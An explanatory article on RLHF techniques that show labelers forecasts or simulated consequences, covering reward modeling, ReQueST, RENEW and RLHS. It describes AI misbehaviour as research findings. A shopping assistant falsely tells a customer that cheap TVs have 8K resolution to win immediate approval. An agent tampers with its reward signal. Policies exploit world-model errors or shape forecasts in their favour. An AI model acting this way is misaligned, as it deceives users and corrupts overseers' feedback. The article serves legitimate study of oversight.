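# Showing Labelers Model-Predicted Consequences Before They Give Feedback

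## How labelers' expectations enter training, and what a displayed forecast changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Labelers, the people who make these judgments, typically compare two outputs and pick the better one. They can see all of a poem when they judge it, but the quality of medical advice, code or a plan for moving a company's database to new servers depends mostly on what happens when somebody acts on it, so labelers have to guess what will happen.

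One remedy is to have a model predict the consequences of each output and show labelers the prediction before they choose. The prediction could be a probability of success, a written description of the outcome, a simulated user's experience or a video of a robot carrying out the action. Better-informed choices should make better training data. But labelers may just copy the prediction, and then their own judgment adds nothing. An AI system that learns which predictions win approval may also start to produce those predictions.

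### From a comparison to a trained model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the simplest form of RLHF into four steps. First, labelers rank possible outputs of a language model by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, if several labelers judged the same output, the developer merges their rankings, for instance by majority. Third, the developer fits a second model, called the reward model, to the merged rankings so that it can score any output. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, which researchers call the policy, to produce outputs that score higher.

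Fitting a reward model requires a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, that every item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of output $y$ in answer to request $x$. The probability that a labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

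$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probability that a labeler chooses one output over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. In the notation of *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024), it minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the output the labeler chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The policy is then trained to maximize the fitted score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

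This procedure does not record why the labeler chose a plan. If a labeler picks the worse of two plans because they wrongly expect it to go well, the fitting step raises that plan's score by exactly as much as if it had gone well, and the policy moves toward similar plans.

### The prediction inside a label

In research on simulated robots, labelers compare short clips of behavior, and the standard assumption is that they prefer the clip with the larger total reward. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) give a counterexample in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. A robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly, so each time step lowers its reward. Clip A takes one time step and clip B takes two, so A has the larger total reward. A labeler who thinks the left side of the grid is a dead end will still choose B. One who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears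 on the right, will choose A. Both labelers want the robot to reach the treasure quickly, but they disagree about what happens after the clip ends.

Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a clip by what they call its bootstrapped return,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T),$$

where the sum is the reward within the clip and $V(s_T)$ is the labeler's own estimate of everything that will follow from the final state. Nothing requires $V$ to be right. They prove that, if the labeler's choices between clips agree with the labeler's preferences over the futures he or she imagines, then fitting both terms recovers what the labeler actually wants, even when the imagined futures are wrong. In chess, say, a labeler may keep choosing clips in which the opponent loses the queen. Fitting both terms lets the trained system conclude that the labeler cares about winning and regards the queen as a means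 to it.

An ordinary reward model for text has one score and no separate $V$, so it mixes what the labeler wants with what the labeler predicts. Separating the two is harder for text than for robot clips, because a clip shows some of the reward directly, while nearly all the value of a page of advice lies in $V$.

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested how well people guess which of two plans will help them more. The 126 participants answered multi-step math and trivia questions with help from plans that language models had written. Each of the 300 questions had two plans. Users first picked the one they expected to help more, and then the software gave them one of the two at random. The researchers collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts and worked out which plan let people answer more accurately and quickly, correcting for differences in skill.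 The plan that users preferred was also the more helpful one for 52.0% of the math questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Those two figures probably slightly understate how well people judge plans. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so the measurement of which plan helped more is noisy, and noise pulls any measure of agreement toward one half. Balepur and colleagues also found that, across the whole data set, users did about as well with the plans they had rejected as with the plans they had picked, which is harder to attribute to noise.

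Some of the flaws were hard to see from reading the plans. One question asked for the country where the sport played by the Auckland Aces originated. The plan that users preferred used a single search, but when someone tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The other plan split the work into two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it got the answer. Choosing correctly required predicting how the search tool would behave. A forecast could supply that prediction, though GPT-4o, the model tested here, was not much good at it either. When it read both plans, it identified the more helpful one 58.7% of the time in math and 56.3% in trivia. When it carried out the plans itself, its results identified the more helpful plan 57.3% and 62.7% of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may do much better.

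### Changing what labelers expect changes what they prefer

If labels reflect labelers' expectations, then changing those expectations should change the labels. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* for one expectation, how capable the labeler thinks the trained agent will be. Their motivating example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly, but if the trained car will sometimes swerve, a labeler who rewards the cliff road is teaching it to take a route where it could fall off.

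Their preference model keeps the Bradley-Terry form but changes a clip's score to $\alpha \sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t)$. The new part is $\pi_{\text{belief}}$, the policy that the labeler imagines the agent will follow. The advantage $A$ is how much better an action is than what the agent would do on average in the same state, $\gamma$ discounts later steps, and $\alpha$ sets how consistently the labeler follows the score.

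In the human study, participants compared 15 pairs of videos from a driving simulator. Both videos in a pair showed legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched nothing. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group. The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. Those who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen the competent car ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31 (0 means the two groups overlap completely, and 1 means they do not overlap). The control group did not differ significantly from either of the others. The study therefore supports a difference between people given opposite expectations, but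 it does not establish how much either video changed people's choices compared with watching nothing.

Labelers' beliefs about how an agent will act can affect how well the trained agent performs. Dandekar and colleagues ran simulated labelers on a small grid with cliffs, varying how often the agent acted at random and how often the labeler assumed it would. For an agent that never acted at random, correct beliefs led to an average return of 7.92, and the belief that it would act at random half the time led to 3.47. For an agent that did act at random half the time, the correct belief led to −7.36, and the belief that it never would led to −8.45. However, an agent that acted at random 10% of the time did better when labelers assumed it never would (3.11) than when they held the correct belief (1.47). Dandekar and colleagues also prove a bound for an idealized case with noise-free labels and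 a policy small enough to store as a table. If the labeler misjudges the value of an action by $\delta$, the trained policy loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in expected return, which is ten times the error when $\gamma = 0.9$.

A single video changed these labels. Dandekar and colleagues recommend using such videos to correct labelers' expectations, and they call it manipulation when the clips misrepresent the agent's behavior, for example by hiding its failures. The interface works equally well for both purposes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) goes further in deliberately influencing labelers, using extra information, training and reworded questions to lead them to make choices that match the developer's formula. A displayed forecast is a similar intervention, aimed at the labeler's beliefs about one particular output.

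### Correcting the belief or correcting for it

A developer who suspects that labelers hold wrong beliefs could leave the beliefs alone and reinterpret the labels. Lang and Forré (2025) develop this option in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They start from a well-known failure in training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. When the hand was only in front of the ball, evaluators watching on video sometimes thought it had grasped the ball and rewarded it. A developer who knew what the evaluators believed could treat their approval as approval of grasping, which is what they thought they saw.

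Lang and Forré describe a piece of behavior $\xi$ by the strength $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ of each feature $\omega$, which has a value $R_\omega$ to the labeler. The true worth of the behavior is $\sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi) R_\omega$. The labeler, who sees an observation $o$, reports $\sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o) R_\omega$, where $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how strongly the labeler believes the feature to be present. Because the values are the same in both sums, someone who knew $\epsilon$ could solve for $R$ from the feedback and then use it to evaluate what really happened.

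This doesn't always work. In one of their examples, a labeler judges blocks of code for security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity, but misses the vulnerability in the only block that has one. The labeler's view of vulnerabilities therefore never affects the feedback, which is equally consistent with hating them and liking them, and the learned reward function could end up rewarding them. Adding a block whose vulnerability the labeler notices resolves the ambiguity, even though the labeler still misses the first one. In general, for every bad feature that can occur, labelers must sometimes believe they see it.

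Estimating $\epsilon$ is the difficult part. Lang and Forré suggest using either the internal representations of a language model, perhaps prompted to read like a typical evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version of the model that might share people's blind spots. They present this as a preliminary proposal, without experiments.

A displayed forecast is meant to bring $\epsilon$ closer to $\lambda$ before the labeler answers. For example, a note that a block of code would probably let an attacker read the customer table leads the labeler to believe the code is vulnerable, and the label then reflects that belief. The two approaches can work together, and displaying forecasts partly depends on the other approach, because the developer has to know how far the labeler believed the forecast to know what the label means.

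### Where the idea comes from

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) observed that people cannot directly evaluate some outcomes, including those with delayed effects, such as the release of a new gene into an ecosystem. They proposed that people first train AI agents on simpler tasks, then use those agents to help evaluate the next one. They also suggested that an agent with an explicit model of its environment could use that model to ask for feedback on outcomes that have not yet occurred. They left open whether the helpers' mistakes would grow from one round to the next.

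### The loop

With a forecast in it, one round of training runs as follows.

1. The policy produces two outputs in answer to a request.
2. A forecaster, meaning any model that predicts consequences, predicts what would happen if somebody acted on each output.
3. An interface displays the forecasts next to the outputs.
4. The labeler forms an expectation and chooses.
5. The developer fits the reward model to many such choices.
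6. Reinforcement learning updates the policy, and its new outputs go to the forecaster in the next round.

The fifth step requires choosing whether the reward model receives only the output or also the forecast. Lang and Forré warn against giving a reward model different data from what the labeler saw, because it then attributes the labeler's choice to the wrong things. A reward model that never receives the forecast has to infer from the text of a plan what the forecaster would have predicted. Giving it the forecast solves that problem and makes the score depend directly on the forecast.

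Labelers can learn about consequences from real outcomes, simulated outcomes, or forecasts. Real outcomes are the most trustworthy, but they take time and exist only for the option somebody tried, and nobody wants to wait for the outcome of a dangerous action. Simulated outcomes are made up by a model. *RLHS* (2025), for example, shows evaluators a simulation of a user following a piece of advice before they judge. A forecast states what would probably happen. Simulations are more vivid than forecasts, but a single simulation of a plan that works nine times in ten will usually show only success. A forecast that gives the plan a 0.9 probability of success accounts for the possible failure but gives the labeler little idea of what it would look like.

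The choice of forecaster also matters. The policy may have the most information about its own plan, and it is easy to query. But if it makes its own forecasts, the training signal that reinforces a winning plan also reinforces the forecast that helped it win. A separate forecaster is not directly trained by the labels, and the policy can affect its forecasts only through the plans it writes. The policy could still write plans that happen to get overly optimistic forecasts.

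### Two migration plans

Suppose a policy has written two plans for moving a company's database to new servers. Plan A would succeed with probability 0.9 and plan B with probability 0.6. A labeler who reads the plans without help estimates the probabilities as 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, perhaps because B is shorter and looks familiar, and so picks B.

Now suppose a forecaster displays its honest estimates, 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, which in this example are also correct. Assume the labeler's final estimate is a weighted average, with weight $w$ on the forecast and $1-w$ on the first guess. The final estimates are then $0.6 + 0.3w$ for A and $0.7 - 0.1w$ for B. They are equal at $w = 0.25$, and the labeler picks A when $w$ is higher.

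| Weight on the forecast | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
| 0.25 | 0.675 | 0.675 | tie |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | A |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | A |

The threshold is the labeler's initial lead for B (0.1) divided by the sum of that lead and the forecaster's lead for A (0.3), which gives 0.25. A labeler with a firmer wrong opinion needs to give the forecast more weight to switch to A. If the labeler had started with B ahead by 0.3, that weight would have had to exceed one half.

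If ten labelers with these first guesses judge the pair without forecasts, all ten vote for B. If they see the forecasts and eight give them a weight above 0.25, the vote is eight to two for A. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to this pair alone then puts A's score ahead by $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39. That lead reflects how many labelers switched to A, and would be the same if A's real advantage were half as large.

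The arithmetic depends on honest forecasts, since an inflated number for B would carry the same weight. Even with honest forecasts, if the labeler gives them a weight of 1, there may be no good reason to ask the labeler whether the migration will succeed. Coyne distinguishes labels that are evidence about a fact from labels that carry authority over how a system should behave. When a label is evidence about a fact and the forecaster is more accurate than the labeler, deferring to the forecaster loses nothing. But suppose plan A takes the database offline for eight hours and plan B for one. Whether a better chance of success justifies the longer outage depends on what the company wants, which the forecaster's 0.9 doesn't measure. Coyne recommends splitting such judgments into separate dimensions and collecting each in the way that suits it. Here the labeler could leave the odds to the forecaster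 and say how many hours offline a safer migration is worth.

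## Asking for labels on imagined behavior from a learned world model

In the migration example, the policy wrote the plans and the forecaster only predicted their consequences. A forecaster can also generate the behavior that labelers judge. In research on robots and games, developers train a world model, which predicts how a situation will develop after an action, and use it to generate clips, or rollouts, of behavior that never took place. Labelers judge these much as they would recordings. The reward model can then learn from their labels that driving off a cliff is bad, without anyone having to do it.

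### How ReQueST works

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) built a method of this kind, ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"). They assume that the labeler can recognize good and dangerous situations, that the developer has no formula for identifying them, and that the labeler's time is expensive. The method has six steps.

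1. The developer records behavior in the environment with no labeler present, for instance by letting an agent act at random, and trains a generative model on the recordings. This model learns where episodes start and what each action leads to. It can then assign a probability $p_\phi(\tau)$ to any trajectory $\tau$, meaning a sequence of states and actions.
2. A search procedure looks for the trajectory that maximizes $J(\tau) + \lambda \log p_\phi(\tau)$. The query objective $J$ estimates how useful a label on the trajectory would be, and the second term keeps the trajectory believable.
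3. The labeler watches the trajectory and marks every step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. The developer refits an ensemble of reward models, here four neural networks that learn from the same labels but start from different random weights. The reward for a step is $\sum_c p(c)\,R_c$, where $p(c)$ is the ensemble's average probability for category $c$ and $R_c$ is a fixed value. In one task the values were 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe.
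5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the labeler is satisfied with what the queries reveal about the reward model.
6. The finished agent plans with both models. It tries out sequences of actions in the world model, carries out the start of the sequence with the highest predicted reward, and then plans again.

The constant $\lambda$ sets how realistic the clips must be. At zero, the search may return behavior that is impossible or that a labeler can't understand. At a high value, it returns ordinary behavior that teaches little. Reddy and colleagues got their best results in a racing game by allowing only trajectories that the world model could produce, while a navigation task needed $\lambda = 0$.

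### What each query teaches

Every round produces one trajectory for each of four query objectives. The middle column describes the clips these objectives led to in the racing game.

| Query objective | Clip in the racing game | What the label teaches |
|---|---|---|
| High predicted reward | The car drives down the road and takes a turn | Whether behavior that scores well deserves its score |
| Low predicted reward | The car leaves the road as fast as it can | What danger looks like, which ordinary driving rarely shows |
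| Disagreement in the ensemble | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down | Where the boundary between good and bad lies |
| Novelty | The car stands still | How to score behavior unlike anything labeled so far |

High-reward queries can catch a faulty reward model before any agent acts on it. In the navigation task, an agent has to reach a goal region and stay out of a trap. The first demonstrations showed neutral positions near the start and good ones farther up and to the right, inside the goal. The reward model extrapolated from these that going even farther up and to the right was good. The first high-reward queries therefore landed in the far corner, well past the goal, and the labeler marked them neutral. After a few more rounds, the high-reward queries clustered inside the goal and the low-reward ones inside the trap.

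For disagreement, ReQueST measures how far each network's prediction lies from the ensemble's average:

$$J_u = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_i \,\|\, \bar p\big),$$

averaged over the steps of the trajectory. Here $m$ is the number of networks, $p_i$ is one network's prediction, $\bar p$ is the average prediction, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Suppose two of the four networks give a state a 95% chance of being unsafe and the other two give it 5%. The average is 50% and the disagreement is about 0.71 bits. If all four networks say 50%, the average is the same but the disagreement is zero. The search therefore prefers situations in which a label would prove some of the networks wrong.

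A query is informative in this sense if its answer would improve the reward model. Ideally, the developer would choose the query whose answer most improves the final agent, but nobody can compute that for a realistic task, so the objectives serve as proxies. A displayed forecast, by contrast, is meant to inform the labeler. A labeler who watches an imagined crash doesn't have to predict the outcome, because the clip shows it. The label can also be right when the prediction is wrong, because a position inside the trap is unsafe however unlikely the agent is to end up there.

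### Tests with simulated labelers

Reddy and colleagues ran three tasks, using a program with access to the true reward as the labeler. In the first, a classifier was trained on handwritten digits from 5 to 9 and tested on 0 to 4. In the second, a navigation task, the agent started the test in the opposite corner from training, with a trap between it and the goal. The third, a racing game, had the same conditions in training and testing. Two baselines collected labels on real trajectories, one by following the current reward model and the other by acting at random.

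In the navigation task, ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines had not encountered the trap in training, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

This is weaker evidence for learned simulators than it looks. In the navigation task, Reddy and colleagues wrote the movement rules into the model by hand, and each query was a single jump from the start to any point on the map. The test shows that choosing the right points to ask about helps, but labelers never had to judge a learned prediction in this task. In the digit task, the generative model had already seen all ten digits, while the baseline's queries were limited to 5 to 9. When the researchers tested the reward models for these two tasks under the training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes worse, because real trajectories were more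 relevant data there.

The racing game is the better test. Its world model learned from images and the conditions did not change, yet ReQueST still beat both baselines. It also beat a version that asked about random samples from the same world model, so the choice of queries helped. Leaving out the low-reward queries hurt performance the most.

### Real labelers and a learned 3D simulator

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, replaced the simulated labeler with contractors. Their agent moves through a 3D arena with a first-person view. Its task is to eat three apples, two in the open and one behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version of the arena, the agent can fall off the edge.

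Most of the human work went into the world model. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena and produced about 15,000 trajectories. Labeling took one contractor ten hours. The contractor drew a curve under each clip to show how well the agent was doing at each moment, instead of sorting steps into three categories. The first 500 clips came from random actions. Another 200 came from searches for high or low predicted reward.

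The baseline was R2D2, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by acting in the arena and was given the true reward. Even in the best case, R2D2 fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned to stay on. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them accidental falls by contractors who were exploring. But ReQueST's agent was less capable, eating two of the three apples on average, compared with three for R2D2 and one for an agent that moved at random.

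Rahtz and colleagues also removed every recording that contained a fall, retrained the world model and collected new labels. The resulting agent was about as safe as before, so it could learn from the labels to avoid the edge even though its world model was trained without any falls. This worked because contractors gave the lowest score as soon as the agent came close to the edge. The researchers point out that some dangers have no such margin. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor is safe until it lets go.

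A second version of the arena tested tampering. The environment communicated the reward through the distance between two blocks, so an agent that pushed them apart could raise its own reward. R2D2 did so and barely performed the task. Only ReQueST's agent could perform it, because it learned from the labels to stay away from the blocks. This approach requires labelers to recognize tampering, and Rahtz and colleagues expect that future systems may tamper in ways people can't recognize.

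The simulator's quality limited the labels. Its small images were often blurry, and apples shimmered in and out of view. The researchers told contractors to draw a zero both when they could not tell what was happening and when the view was clear but contained no apple, so the labels did not distinguish failed forecasts from uneventful ones. The researchers also ended up choosing settings for the reward model by testing agents in the actual arena, which a developer could not safely do if falls were harmful.

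### Comparing imagined clips

ReQueST needs a label on every step. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) instead have the labeler choose the better of two whole clips. Before each move, the agent's planner tries many sequences of actions in the world model, refines the best ones and tries again. Their method, MoP-RL, saves some of these attempts, good and bad, and turns them into comparisons, so the clips take almost no extra work to produce.

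It chooses the pairs with the largest expected information gain about the labeler's reward function $r$,

$$H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[H(\text{answer} \mid r)\big],$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when the ensemble as a whole can't predict the answer. The second is small when each network is confident in its own prediction. With an ensemble standing in for the possible reward functions, this is the same quantity as ReQueST's disagreement measure, applied to the answer to a comparison. It gives the same 0.71 bits in the example above.

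In a simple maze with 60 comparisons, MoP-RL reached the goal in all 16 test runs after 30 training runs. PEBBLE, a preference-learning method without a world model, needed 200 training runs. But MoP-RL had first used 1,000 trajectories to learn how the maze works, while PEBBLE had used 150 for its initial exploration. MoP-RL's advantage therefore holds only if one world model serves many users or tasks, as Liu and colleagues intend. In a version of the maze with image input, both methods had 2,000 exploratory trajectories and 1,000 comparisons. MoP-RL succeeded 25% of the time, or 68.8% when it started with ten demonstrations, and PEBBLE never succeeded. A program made all the comparisons without mistakes and skipped pairs that were too close.

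### What followed

ReQueST, its 3D successor and MoP-RL showed that labels on imagined behavior can train an agent, using world models far cruder than today's. Later work changed how queries are chosen, which people or models judge them, and what question those judges answer.

In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) studied the case where a developer has only a fixed set of recordings, such as hospital records, and cannot experiment. They argue that queries should narrow down which policies could still be the best, because learning as much as possible about the reward wastes labels on differences that would not affect the choice of policy. Their algorithm selects rollouts to be labeled that look promising under the current uncertainty, then picks its final policy cautiously, with a penalty wherever the world model's or the reward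 model's predictions are uncertain.

They also prove a bound on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. For queries about recorded behavior, and leaving out logarithmic factors, it has the form

$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \frac{A}{\sqrt{N_o}} + \frac{B}{\sqrt{N_p}},$$

where $N_o$ is the number of recorded transitions and $N_p$ the number of labeled comparisons. $A$ is large when the recordings rarely show what the best policy would do. Four times as many labels halve the second term and leave the first unchanged, so labels about what people want can't make up for a poor model of what will happen.

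By 2025, agents could be trained inside world models without people judging imagined clips. The agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) improves by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts alone, using a reward model learned from recorded data. People still judged imagined behavior to evaluate finished policies. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted a video model to predict what a robot's four cameras would show, and human evaluators scored each eight-second rollout as a success or a failure. In ordinary scenes, the scores ranked eight versions of a policy accurately, although predicted success rates were lower than real ones. The team also edited hazards into the scenes to look for unsafe behavior. Like ReQueST's low-reward queries, this lets evaluators judge situations that would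 be too dangerous to stage.

Models are taking over even this role. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) uses a vision-language model to score the rollouts, and the results have a correlation of 0.989 with real robot tests.

### Letting a person make the clips

The labeler has to wait while the system searches for informative clips. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, ran ReQueST with a real user in the racing game and measured the delay. One 50-step clip took more than three minutes to compute. The version with the best balance of driving and safety needed 75 clips and 3,675 labels, which meant about four hours of waiting on top of 102 minutes of labeling.

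Their method, DROPJ, has a person play the game inside the learned simulator and deliberately visit unsafe states. Five minutes of play supplied all the clips. These clips were more varied than ReQueST's on a standard measure, but agents trained on them with the same kind of labels drove only slightly better, and the difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.06$). Because the player makes the clips before any reward model exists, the clips can't target that model's mistakes as high-reward queries do. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest adding a few rounds of ReQueST's search afterwards if there is enough computing time.

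DROPJ also records a reason for each preference. The labeler first says whether each clip is safe, and compares them only if both are. The training label is 1 if only the first clip is safe, and 0.75 if both are safe and the first is better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 0.75 moves the first clip's lead in score toward $\ln(0.75/0.25)$, or about 1.1, while a label of 1 keeps increasing the lead. The reward model therefore separates safe from unsafe driving more strongly than fast from slow.

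Agents trained with reasons spent less time on the grass than those trained on the same number of plain preferences ($p = 0.004$ and $p = 0.02$ for the two plain versions), and they slowed down for turns. But they covered less new track than the better of the two plain versions. Giving reasons added less than a second to each answer.

Kazantzidis and colleagues also had a second person answer all 600 of DROPJ's queries. Both labelers skipped 172 of them, partly because the simulator had produced something impossible or unclear. When both answered, they disagreed on 2% of queries with at least one unsafe clip and 23% of queries where both clips were safe. Their agreement on safety is reassuring because the method depends on it. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the safety answers, the agent was somewhat robust to 10% of them being wrong but failed when more than 15% were.

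### When a label rewards the simulator's mistake

Skipping impossible clips protects the training data only if labelers notice them and regard them as a problem. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives an example in which two imagined agents start at the same point in a maze and reach the same goal. One takes seven steps along the corridors, while the other takes three because the world model lets it pass through a wall. A labeler who is asked which agent did better may well choose the faster one. Fitting the reward model to that answer can raise the score of every step in the winning clip, including the one through the wall. The planner is then more likely to choose the shortcut, and a real robot that follows it hits the wall. This is a form of model exploitation, in which a policy scores well because of the world model's errors.

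Comparisons of whole clips are more vulnerable to this problem than ReQueST's labels on single steps. A labeler who marks each position as goal, trap or neither will label it correctly however the agent got there. The planner can still try to use the hole in the wall, but the labels don't increase the reward for doing so. Bhamidipaty and colleagues illustrate the danger with a diagram but do not test how often people choose the shortcut. The skipped queries in the racing game suggest that labelers with a skip button catch at least some impossible clips.

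Their remedy is to ask a different question: which clip is more physically realistic? The answers train the world model itself. The formula is again Bradley-Terry, but a clip's score is now the log-probability that the world model $\hat T_\theta$ gives to its transitions,

$$\ell_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \log \hat T_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

If the labeler rejects the clip with the wall, training lowers the probability of passing through walls. RENEW directs these questions to the places where an ensemble of world models disagrees most, since errors are most likely there.

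Training a world model from scratch on comparisons took about a million labels to match or beat one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. Repairing an existing model took far fewer. In mazes ten cells wide, 1,600 labels raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2% with RENEW, and to 93.2% with questions spread evenly. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, RENEW improved the model, while evenly spread questions made it worse. But in two control tasks with continuous movement, spreading questions evenly worked better than RENEW when the method drew two candidate transitions for each question.

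A program that knew the true rules gave all these answers, and each clip was a single transition. The experiments therefore leave open how well the remedy works with human labelers and longer clips. They measured the world model's errors and uncertainty, but not whether an agent trained in the repaired model behaves better.

The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) draws the same distinction for robot evaluation, where an evaluator of a generated rollout must judge both whether the policy succeeded and whether the video is faithful. Some evaluators combine the two judgments in a single score. Separate scores are more useful for training, since a low score for fidelity is a reason to improve the world model and a low score for success is a reason to improve the policy.

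Asking labelers whether a prediction is realistic works best when everyone knows the answer. Bhamidipaty and colleagues rely on people recognizing at once when an object passes through a wall, and they exclude subtler physics such as the flow of fluids. A labeler who reads that a database migration will fail in its third hour has no similar intuition to rely on. Forecasts about advice, code and plans will mostly need another check, such as comparing them with what actually happened.

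## Simulating what happens after a user follows the advice

Advice has consequences only if someone acts on it, so a forecast has to cover both what the user will do and what will happen as a result. In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a model simulates both, and the labeler judges the advice after seeing the simulated outcome. Kaiqu Liang and four colleagues at Princeton University developed the method. Their paper, *RLHS*, dates from January 2025 and appeared in July 2026 in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

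An earlier workshop version of *RLHS* emphasized delaying feedback until people had seen the consequences. Delaying feedback is practical when consequences appear immediately. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, trains agents on household tasks in a text-based environment. When an agent takes an apple from a cabinet, the environment confirms that it has the apple, and the training procedure scores the recorded action again using that confirmation. But the consequences of bad advice may take months to appear, so RLHS simulates them.

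### Why immediate approval rewards false good news

The main experiments take place in an imaginary shop. In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and can see three options, priced at $1,021, $1,486 and $1,816. The shopping assistant, which is the policy here, also has a table of product features, which lists all three sets as having only 4K. An assistant trained on immediate feedback told the customer that the two cheaper sets had 8K. The customer chose the cheapest one, pleased to be saving $465.

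A rating given at this moment measures what the researchers call the foresight value of the conversation. Count time steps $k$ from the end of the conversation, and let $s_k$ be the situation, $a_k$ the customer's action, $r$ the resulting reward to the customer and $\gamma$ the discount on later steps. In slightly simplified notation, the foresight value over $N$ steps is

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim P_{\text{human}},\; a_k \sim \pi_{\text{human}}}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N} \gamma^k\, r(s_k,a_k)\right].$$

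Here $\pi_{\text{human}}$ describes how the customer acts, and $P_{\text{human}}$ is the customer's own prediction of what will happen. Both depend on what the customer believes after the conversation. The assistant can therefore raise the foresight value by guiding the customer to a better purchase or by making the customer expect more from a bad one. Raising expectations is often easier, since it works even when the shop stocks nothing suitable.

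Marklund and Van Roy's formula for robot clips also included the labeler's estimate of the future. Unlike a robot on a grid, which can't talk to the labeler, a shopping assistant can change that estimate with a sentence.

### Taking the prediction out of the assistant's reach

RLHS replaces the customer's prediction with that of a world model. The result is the AI-expected hindsight value:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}^{\text{AI}} = \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim P_{\text{AI}},\; a_k \sim \pi_{\text{human}}}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N} \gamma^k\, r(s_k,a_k)\right].$$

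The customer still decides based on the conversation, so $\pi_{\text{human}}$ is the same in both formulas. But the outcome now comes from $P_{\text{AI}}$, and the world model's prompt leaves out the conversation. The decoupling argument for RLHS is that flattering text can still change what the customer buys, but it can't improve how a given purchase turns out.

Suppose a television with 8K is worth 1 to the customer, one without it is worth −1 and buying nothing is worth 0. If the assistant's false claim leaves the customer 95% sure that the cheapest set has 8K, the foresight value of buying it is $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.90$. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a value of 0, so immediate feedback favors the false claim. Now suppose the world model predicts a 2% chance that the set has 8K. The hindsight value of the false claim is $0.02 - 0.98 = -0.96$, so hindsight feedback favors the honest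 answer. In the researchers' example, an assistant trained with hindsight answered that none of the sets had 8K, and the customer bought nothing.

The argument depends on the world model being roughly right. If it had estimated an 80% chance of 8K, the false claim would have scored 0.60 and training would have reinforced it. Decoupling stops the assistant from causing such an error through the conversation, but the error can still happen for other reasons, and the assistant could still learn to steer customers toward products that the world model overrates.

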